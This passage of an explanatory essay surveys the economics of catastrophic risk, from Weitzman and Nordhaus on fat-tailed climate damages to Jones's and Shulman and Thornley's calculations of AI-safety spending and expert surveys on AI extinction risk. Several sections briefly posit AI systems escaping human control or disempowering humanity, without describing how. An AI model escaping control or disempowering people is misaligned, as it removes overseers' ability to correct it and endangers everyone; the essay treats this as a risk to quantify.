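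Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that the infinity is easy to remove, but objected that the number replacing it is uncomfortably large and depends on obscure details. Pindyck's calculation supports both sides, because it shows that fat tails don't automatically call for more spending and that the answer changes with a limit nobody knows how to set.

Nordhaus also doubted that the tails are fat enough. Antarctic ice cores record temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. The two rise and fall together, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation overstates how much warming the gas causes. Nordhaus therefore treated the estimate from this correlation, about 11°C, as an upper limit and suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. Weitzman answered that even limited warming could do practically unlimited harm. The ice cores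 also cover only concentrations of about 180 to 280 parts per million, well below today's.

To estimate how severe the harm could be, Nordhaus examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods. From the shape of the tail, Nordhaus concluded that expected losses would be infinite only if η, which measures risk aversion, were at least 4, higher than economists usually find. But for declines of more than 70%, Nordhaus's own estimate implies a threshold of about 3.4, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives as usual for η. The data may also understate the harm from a global catastrophe, because these were collapses of single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

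A more damaging objection is that the theorem does not model any policy, so we cannot infer from an infinite expected loss how much a given measure would reduce it. If no measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between measures that work in milder cases.

Weitzman doubted that governments could wait to learn how bad the warming will be and still act in time, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman 2012) cites calculations in which the concentration peaks at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stop. A century later it is still about 650, and after a thousand years it is about 500. Reflecting sunlight would cool the planet more quickly, and Weitzman wanted research on it, but it has its own dangers.

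The last objection is that other catastrophes have tails too. Pindyck imagines twelve threats, each of which would justify spending 10% of national income if it were the only one. Together they would take 120%, so spending on each must fall. Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen threats are comparable and that climate change looked the most worrying, partly because its probabilities are much less well known than those of asteroid impacts. That may be a reason to put climate change first, but income still limits total spending.

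By 2011 the two sides had moved closer. Nordhaus concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that there is no universal rule for when benefit-cost analysis applies. Weitzman still wanted economists to do these analyses, but to show how much the results depend on guesses about extremes.

### Paying a premium against the tail

The more useful part of Weitzman's argument doesn't need infinite losses. People buy fire insurance even though it costs more than their expected loss, because a fire could ruin them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe destroys 90% of consumption. The expected loss is 0.9% of consumption. With η = 2, expected utility is

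0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09

A guaranteed consumption level of 1 ÷ 1.09, or 91.7% of today's, gives the same utility. People would therefore give up as much as 8.3% of consumption to remove the risk, about nine times the expected loss. The figure is 2.3% if η is 1 and 29% if η is 3. An analysis that only adds up expected dollars would value removing the risk at the expected loss in all three cases.

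Ordinary insurance spreads losses among many policyholders, few of whom have a fire in the same year. A climate catastrophe would hit everyone at once, which makes protection against it harder to price, as the Cato Institute points out. There would also be nobody left to pay compensation, so the "insurance" consists of cutting emissions to make the catastrophe less likely, as Weitzman acknowledges. The next table gives Weitzman's estimates of the chance of extreme warming at different greenhouse gas concentrations. This warming would take centuries to develop fully.

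| Greenhouse gases, parts per million | 6°C or more, thin tail | 6°C or more, fat tail | 12°C or more, thin tail | 12°C or more, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 4% | Almost 0 | 0.5% |
| 700 | 14% | 15% | About 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 39% | 0.7% | 5% |

Stopping at 500 instead of 700 lowers the chance of 6°C by 14 percentage points with a thin tail and by 11 with a fat one. The case for insuring against 6°C therefore hardly depends on the shape of the tail, although the case for insuring against 12°C does. Quiggin (2017) similarly concluded that most of the harm from emissions comes from high values of climate sensitivity, even if one ignores fat tails and all outcomes with a probability of 1% or less. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018), Quiggin adds that people routinely insure against events with a probability below 5%, such as car crashes.

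The insurance argument does not establish how much to spend. Weitzman offered only a rough benchmark, that the United States already spent about 3% of national income on a clean environment. Pindyck pointed out that the decision depends on how much each cut in emissions costs and how much it changes the probabilities of different outcomes.

### What reached policy

In the United States, catastrophic climate risk entered policy mainly through the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A federal working group published the first government-wide figures in 2010, using three models called DICE, PAGE and FUND. DICE included an average cost of catastrophe, based on a survey of experts, in its ordinary damage formula. PAGE added a chance of a large, sudden loss once warming passed a threshold, and FUND had no separate term for catastrophe.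 The group cut off climate sensitivity at 10°C, the kind of arbitrary limit that Weitzman had criticised.

The working group's central figure was $21 a tonne. To represent worse outcomes, it also published the 95th percentile of the results, $65. This gave agencies an indication of how high the harm might be, but the dispute was about the worst 5% of outcomes, and the 95th percentile doesn't depend on how bad those are.

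EPA raised the central estimate to $190 in 2023, using new models and a discount rate of 2%. Its figure was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%, so the choice of discount rate, which Stern and Nordhaus had disagreed about, still had a large effect on the result.

In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14154 disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026, the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on emissions from vehicles. No new estimate of the risk of the worst outcomes prompted these decisions, which removed both the estimates and some of the main rules that had used them.

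In 2009, Britain stopped basing its carbon values on estimates of the damage emissions cause. Parliament sets a target for emissions, now net zero by 2050, and the government works out the cost per tonne of the most expensive cut needed to reach it. Departments then use that cost as the value of carbon when they appraise a road or a power station. In 2021, the government published a value of £241 a tonne for 2020, within a range of £120 to £361.

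With this method, officials need to estimate what it costs to cut emissions, but not the chance of 10°C of warming or the value of a civilisation. The cost estimates are uncertain too, but officials can at least check them against real projects. The carbon value helps a department find the cheapest way to meet the target, but it cannot show whether the target is worth its cost. Parliament has to judge that when it sets the target, including how much to pay for protection against the worst outcomes.

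## Artificial intelligence: two calculations of how much to spend

Weitzman had no way to put a value on the loss of civilisation. Two calculations for artificial intelligence (AI) avoid that problem by counting mainly the deaths of people now alive and valuing each death at the ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL). The danger is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or help somebody make a weapon such as a lethal virus.

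Jones calculates that the United States should spend a total of 15.8% of GDP a year, or nearly $5 trillion, on reducing the risk from AI. Shulman and Thornley assess whether a single package of measures, including about $1 billion a year for AI, is worth its cost. All three argue that governments spend far too little.

### Consuming or buying safety

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction. After some years that risk either kills everybody or disappears for good. Spending more on safety makes extinction less likely but leaves less to consume in the meantime. At the best budget, one more dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival it could buy. This is the model's first-order condition, and it can be written as

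s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here, s is the share of income that people spend on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what people's remaining years are worth to them, measured in years of consumption. A VSL of $10 million divided by annual American consumption of $56,000 per person gives about 180 years. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a low figure, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income.

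Effectiveness and risk both change as spending grows, so a full answer needs a curve. The model uses

risk = r × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − e)^n]

where n is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The table explains the other letters and gives the values.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| r: risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| f: share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
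| e: share of that removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Years until the risk strikes or passes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |

In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of money lowers it below 0.5%.

### From 40% of GDP to 15.8%

Jones first works out an approximate answer by hand. An average American has about 40 years left to live, but only 30 by the time the risk strikes in ten years. That lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to 135, and discounting at 1% a year lowers it to about 120. Half of the 1% risk is removable, so removing that half is worth

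0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.60, or 60% of a year's GDP

The approximation then subtracts a term for how hard the risk is to reduce, which is 1 divided by the product of e and the number of years:

0.60 − 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

This suggests spending 40% of GDP every year, but the shortcut works only for small budgets. Ten years at 40% adds up to four years' GDP. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP halves the removable risk, so after ten years only a sixteenth of it is left and further spending achieves very little. The shortcut instead assumes that each dollar removes the same amount of risk. It also assumes that giving up a dollar hurts equally at every budget, although people who have already given up 40% of their income would miss another dollar much more.

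The exact condition at the baseline is

2^(10s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The left side represents diminishing returns, and (1 − s)² represents the increasing harm from each further cut in consumption. With diminishing returns alone, the best budget is about 21% of GDP. Including the second effect lowers it to 15.8%, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

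### When the model says to spend nothing

The best budget is zero if even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs. In the approximate version, that happens when

e × number of years × willingness to pay < 1

With the willingness to pay of 0.60 from above, the baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.60 = 3, well above 1. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, willingness to pay falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so people should spend nothing. Dividing e or f by five also brings the product below 1.

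Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs and are not probabilities that spending is worthwhile, because nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove 90% of the removable risk as 10%.

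In Gilson (2026), an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones declined to name an exact figure but said the right one was far above current spending. In slides from August 2025, Jones described spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify.

### A mismatch between costs and benefits

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the willingness to pay in the same model. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP. Yet removing all of the removable risk is worth only about 60% of a year's GDP, and the programme removes two thirds of that risk.

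The two figures conflict because the formula counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. A check in dollars gives the same result. Spending one year's GDP, about $86,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person.

Counting all ten years of cost reduces the 4.23 in the exact condition to 0.42. The first dollar then buys 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget at the baseline is zero. The next table applies this correction to other cases. The published results do not include risks of 5% and 10%, so the middle column's entries for those risks come from the model's formula.

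| Case | Budget by the model's formula, % of GDP a year | Budget with ten years of cost counted, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3 | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% risk | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| 10% risk | 39.5 | 15.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0 |
| 1% risk, with some value placed on future people | 29.5 | 4.9 |

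With the correction, any spending is worthwhile at the baseline effectiveness only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, spending would then not be worthwhile in about four fifths of the simulations. A large budget is still justified if the risk is 5%, the lower of two median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

The model's back-of-the-envelope argument does not have this problem. If a person's value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to them. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of income. But people would pay $100,000 to remove the whole risk, and the model's baseline assumes that spending can remove only half of it, at great expense.

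### What a dollar buys

The assumption about effectiveness may be too pessimistic for small budgets. In the baseline, the first dollar spent reduces the risk only about 40% more than the average dollar would if a whole year's GDP were spent. This rules out the possibility that a few cheap measures could remove a good deal of risk before returns fall. If such measures exist, a budget of a few billion dollars could easily be justified even where a budget of several trillion is not.

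Nobody has shown what the trillions would buy. A *New York Times* article, republished as DT Next's *Future-proofing*, points out that Jones does not suggest how to spend the money. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how quickly companies develop it. Safety work could therefore delay useful products, and the model does not count that loss.

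Spending could also increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. The simulations exclude this possibility because their lowest value for effectiveness is zero.

When probabilities are unknown, Lashkari suggests judging each option at the least favourable probability that seems plausible. This rule would favour more spending when the size of the risk is uncertain, but it could favour no spending when it is unclear whether the spending works.

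### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. In such a catastrophe at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people die, so an American's chance of dying is at least 5/9. A cut of 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
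2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, the present value is $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

The package therefore returns about $1.60 for each dollar. Americans alive today receive roughly 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, which alone exceeds the cost. Most of the inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the package. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the return is over $20 per dollar.

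The size of the cut is a judgement, however. To make it plausible, they ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This thought experiment explains what a cut of 0.1 points means but gives no evidence that the measures would achieve it. The package breaks even at 0.062 points, so the cut could be about a third smaller than claimed and the benefits would still exceed the costs. Their itemised costs come to only $319.6 billion, which would lower the break-even point to about 0.05 points.

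| Part of the package | Cost over ten years, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Federal plan for biological threats | 176.4 |
| National system for detecting new pathogens in water | 122.4 |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to 10 |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to 10 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |

AI accounts for about 3% of these costs, so the result for the whole package is little evidence about whether the AI spending is justified. The same method can be applied to AI alone. If cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion on AI pays for itself if it cuts that chance by about 1 in 65,000. Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century, or about 1% per decade if the risk is constant. The $10 billion would pay for itself by removing about 1/700 of that decade's risk, or 1.5% of it if the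 risk is ten times smaller than Ord's estimate.

This test is much easier to pass than the other model's, mainly because the budget is much smaller. The two calculations also assume very different returns. At the effectiveness Jones assumes for the first dollar, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost almost $9 trillion, about 20 times as much as the package. Neither assumption is based on evidence about what safety research has achieved.

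Only American lives count toward the package's benefits. A $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by the same amount would fail this test, though Shulman and Thornley point out that it could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's work, Chevalier (2025) warns that some countries might instead let others pay, or even take more risks with AI while the United States slows down.

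### Arguing from future generations

If a government counted the future lives that extinction would prevent, almost any safety budget would look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley reject this argument as a basis for democratic policy. In their examples, a government that followed it might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or keep colonies of trained people underground, permanently cut off from everyone else. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would soon remove it from office.

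They also argue that such a government would not be much safer than one that relied on benefit-cost analysis, because the best measures for preventing extinction already pass a benefit-cost test and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halve the first probability, the total falls to 0.5%. A detection system that halves the second probability then removes only another 0.25 percentage points, half of what it would have removed alone.

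Benefit-cost analysis can still include concern for future people to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for it. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

Ord disputes the claim that concern for the future leads to extreme policies. Someone can believe that people matter equally no matter when they live and still think that governments may demand only limited sacrifices, just as most people who value foreigners' lives equally don't think they must give away everything they own. Some reasons to prevent extinction, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations, do not depend on the number of future people. Ord's own proposal is modest. It would raise world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of world output, with 1% as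 a possible long-term target.

Thornley accepted that some arguments about the future avoid extreme conclusions, but replied that a government cannot use them to determine how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to deserve funding. That is a fair objection to using them in a budget. Ord's answer still succeeds against the broader claim, because a limit on sacrifice is part of ordinary morality and was not invented to rescue this one argument.

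In the other model, Jones adds future people equal in number to the present population and values each of their lives at twice an average American's remaining life. That raises the best budget from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With a future population in the trillions, the budget would depend almost entirely on the size of that population.

### The value of a statistical life when everyone is at risk

Both calculations take a value that holds only for small risks to individuals and apply it to a catastrophe. For a 1% risk, this matters less if people can spread the payment over time. Suppose that remaining life is worth 120 years of consumption and risk aversion (the η of the climate calculations) is 2, as in Jones's model. Multiplying 120 years by 1% gives the value of removing the risk as 120% of a year's consumption. If people had to pay in a single year, they would give up about 55% of that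 year's consumption. Over ten years they would give up 10.7% a year, close to the 12% a year that multiplication gives.

It is harder to say whether extinction is as bad as the sum of 8 billion separate deaths. Calculations based on the value of a statistical life treat a disaster that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity the same as a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each person's risk is the same. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) acknowledges that many people would consider the 10% chance of extinction worse.

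Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, offer an evolutionary reason for this. Because extinction, unlike an individual's death, leaves no surviving children or relatives, humanity may have good reason to avoid it more strongly than individuals avoid their own deaths. Surveys that Shulman and Thornley cite also suggest a stronger aversion to extinction, but they show that such opinions are unstable. The share of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences.

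Chevalier looks at what governments actually pay to reduce catastrophic risks. Asteroids, like AI, can threaten everybody, and the United States had spent $3 billion on planetary defence since 2015, by a generous estimate. If that spending halved each American's yearly risk of being killed by an asteroid, 2.4 in a million, for ten years, it saved about 4,000 American lives in expectation. The government then paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she uses as a benchmark. This may be because people care less about extinction than the value of a statistical life implies, or because they find such small probabilities hard to judge.

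The asteroid comparison depends heavily on the risk estimate. Chevalier assumes that an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation would kill every American, and does not account for the large asteroids astronomers had already found. NASA's 2017 team expected undiscovered asteroids to kill about 180 people a year worldwide, including seven or eight Americans. Halving that risk for ten years would save about 38 Americans, at nearly $80 million each. On those numbers, the government paid far more than the VSL for each American life saved, even if the benefits last longer than a decade. The comparison therefore cannot show that people place a low value on preventing extinction.

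### Was Covid's 4% of GDP a price?

Jones also makes a comparison with Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP while responding to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the population. Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk, which suggests giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it.

The 4% loss, however, was the combined result of government orders, people's own decisions to stay at home, and disruption to businesses, and nobody chose it. Jones agrees that there is little reason to consider it the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues had estimated that, at an expected death rate of 0.44%, Americans would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, which is seven times the actual loss.

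Another problem with the yardstick is that it compares the lost output with the deaths that occurred rather than the deaths that the precautions prevented. A loss of 4% is about $3,400 per person. At $10 million per life, that loss was worthwhile if the precautions lowered the average person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, about a tenth of the 0.3% death rate. A reduction of that size seems plausible, but the output loss and the death rate are not enough to establish it.

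Chevalier also notes that people who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves first, whereas someone who pays for AI safety gets no more protection than someone who doesn't. Covid-19 is evidence that people will accept large losses when a danger is visible and their own precautions help, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would pay taxes for years to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

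### How much risk could AI's benefits justify?

The budget calculations assume that companies will develop advanced AI in any case. In an earlier paper, Jones asks whether they should, given that AI might make people much richer or kill them all. In the model, society either adopts AI permanently and faces a single risk of extinction, or never adopts it and keeps growing at 2% a year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

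| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. There is a limit to how much better off more consumption can make people who already live well, and they would lose everything in an extinction. The benefit of living longer has no such limit. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would rise from 100 to 200 years, and a risk of more than one in four would be worth taking.

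That last result depends partly on the welfare of future generations, which the model includes along with that of people now alive. Fewer deaths with an unchanged birth rate also mean a larger population. The model leaves out the option of waiting, and a 29% risk is not worth taking if a few years of safety research could lower it to 5% first.

Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* adds a six-month pause to the model. The pause lowers the yearly risk of running AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. It increases welfare by up to 3.3% when people value extra consumption highly and the research works well or the discount rate is low. In most other cases it reduces welfare slightly, because the benefits of AI arrive later. In August 2025 Houlden reported a programming error in a further calculation of the best length for a pause, and said that a pause was best in some cases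 once the code was corrected.

Growiec and Prettner are much more cautious in the April 2026 version of their paper. They find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, assuming that AI raises growth to 30% a year, risk aversion is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. Most of the difference from the earlier table comes from how they value life. Their results imply that they set consumption today at about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. With a value of six, their formula would give a maximum acceptable risk of about 16%.

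Growiec and Prettner's estimates of willingness to pay depend less on this choice, because they use a risk aversion of 1, at which a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and another 1% risk of extinction 50 years later, people would give up at least 12% of their consumption every year forever. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But the 12% figure assumes that both risks are removed completely, and their model doesn't include how much actual spending would reduce them.

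## Whether the methods used for asteroids and pandemics carry over to AI

A benefit-cost analysis uses the same calculation for AI as for asteroids and pandemics, with the same inputs: the probability of a catastrophe, the damage it would cause, the share of the risk that the spending would remove, and the cost. These inputs are harder to find for AI, and companies and governments create the risk and can change it.

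### Where the probabilities come from

Astronomers use a count of asteroids and the laws of motion to estimate the chance of an impact, and they can compare that estimate with craters and thousands of small impacts. The count can still be badly wrong. NASA's 2003 estimate of the number of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres was almost four times its 2017 estimate, but astronomers found the error by searching further. Pandemic researchers have records of deaths from a few centuries, and their estimates of the yearly toll differ by a factor of ten. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so the probabilities for AI come from asking people how likely they think one is.

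Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023. They had written to around 20,000, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, and 15% answered. Each respondent received one of three questions at random. The median answer was 5% for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 10% when the question was limited to cases in which people fail to control AI, and 5% when it was limited to the next 100 years.

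Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks from the medians, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, which was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

The choice between median and mean matters more. For the first question, the mean was 16.2%, three times the median. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so an analyst who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, even though a minority of very high estimates raises it.

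In a 2022 tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, to debate their estimates, and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). After four months, neither group had changed the other's estimates much. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

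The next table adds the newest results. The figure for 2025 is a mean and the others are medians.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society by 2030, from dangerous capabilities alone | 21.5% |
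| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| The same panel, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

The last two rows come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every few months. An earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), surveyed 277 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

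These answers specify a number of deaths, so they can be converted into an expected loss. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 10% chance by 2100 means at least 80 million expected deaths, or about 1.1 million a year. A 2% chance means about 215,000 a year. The published estimates for pandemics run from 240,000 to 2.5 million a year, so these answers put AI in roughly the same range.

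The 2025 result is much harder to use because it groups together losses of very different sizes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophes, but at $10 million per life, the deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. An expert worried about fraud and another worried about an engineered virus could therefore both answer 10% while expecting very different losses.

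### How far the answers shift

Different groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% at a public event at Harvard on AI risk, where attendees answered nearly the same question as in the 2023 survey. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The 2023 survey is less prone to this bias because its invitation did not mention risk. Its respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%.

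The form of the question can matter even more. AI Impacts describes an experiment by the tournament's organisers in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. One of the organisers, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that this affected the experts less than the public, because most experts already had a view. That is plausible, since a person who has never considered the question has no settled probability to report and so takes one from the examples.

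### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- **Induction** uses past cases. Insurers know how often similar drivers have crashed, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species tell us little about whether people could lose control of an AI system.
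- **Deduction** uses a reliable model. Asteroids are the exception among existential risks, because physics connects the size of an asteroid with how often one hits and how much damage it does. No such theory exists for technological progress and government.
- **Judgement** is what remains, and it persuades only people who trust the forecaster.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that they can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably, with a standard scoring rule, that the other forecaster is better. Someone who always says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

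They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule adds to this, because a forecaster who calls an event impossible suffers an infinite penalty if it happens. (For extinction the penalty is an odd incentive, as nobody would be left to impose it.)

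The last, political part of the argument is that a government restricting what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object most to burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, but they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

Forecasts of AI milestones are different, because people can check them later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast of AI performance in 2025 on five tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Experts can also underestimate the pace of progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium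 Prize Problems by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported. Such results show whose view of the pace to trust, though they don't test anyone's estimate of extinction. In the 2026 panel, the pace alone changed the estimated risk by a factor of five.

### What a decision needs from the number

The surveys allow a test of Shulman and Thornley's point that spending is often justified as long as the risk is above some low value. In the previous section, spending $10 billion on AI safety over ten years paid for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. The table shows what share of the risk this reduction represents, assuming the risk is constant over time.

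| Estimate | Risk per decade | Share of the decade's risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% | 3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Toby Ord | 1% | 0.15% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | Over 10% | Less than 0.02% |

Even on the superforecasters' estimate, the $10 billion needs to remove only about 3% of the risk to be worthwhile. For a budget of trillions, the answer depends on whose estimate is used. In Jones's model, at its baseline effectiveness and with all ten years of cost counted, no spending is justified unless the risk is above 2.4%, and only the estimate in the last row is that high. Someone who believes that the risk is one in a million per century would reject even the $10 billion, since removing the whole risk would not be worth that much.

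A government that declines to use a probability still has to decide whether to spend money on the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against its 1986 launch without large trials to support their warning. When doing nothing is just one of the options, the decision has to rest on imprecise and disputed probabilities. A government that rejects the $10 billion because it expects too little benefit is acting as if the money would cut the risk by less than 1 in 65,000.

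A reader of the essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast an event without precedent when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. If such forecasts are too unreliable to support a restriction, they cannot show that restrictions backfire either. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but does not reduce the risk.

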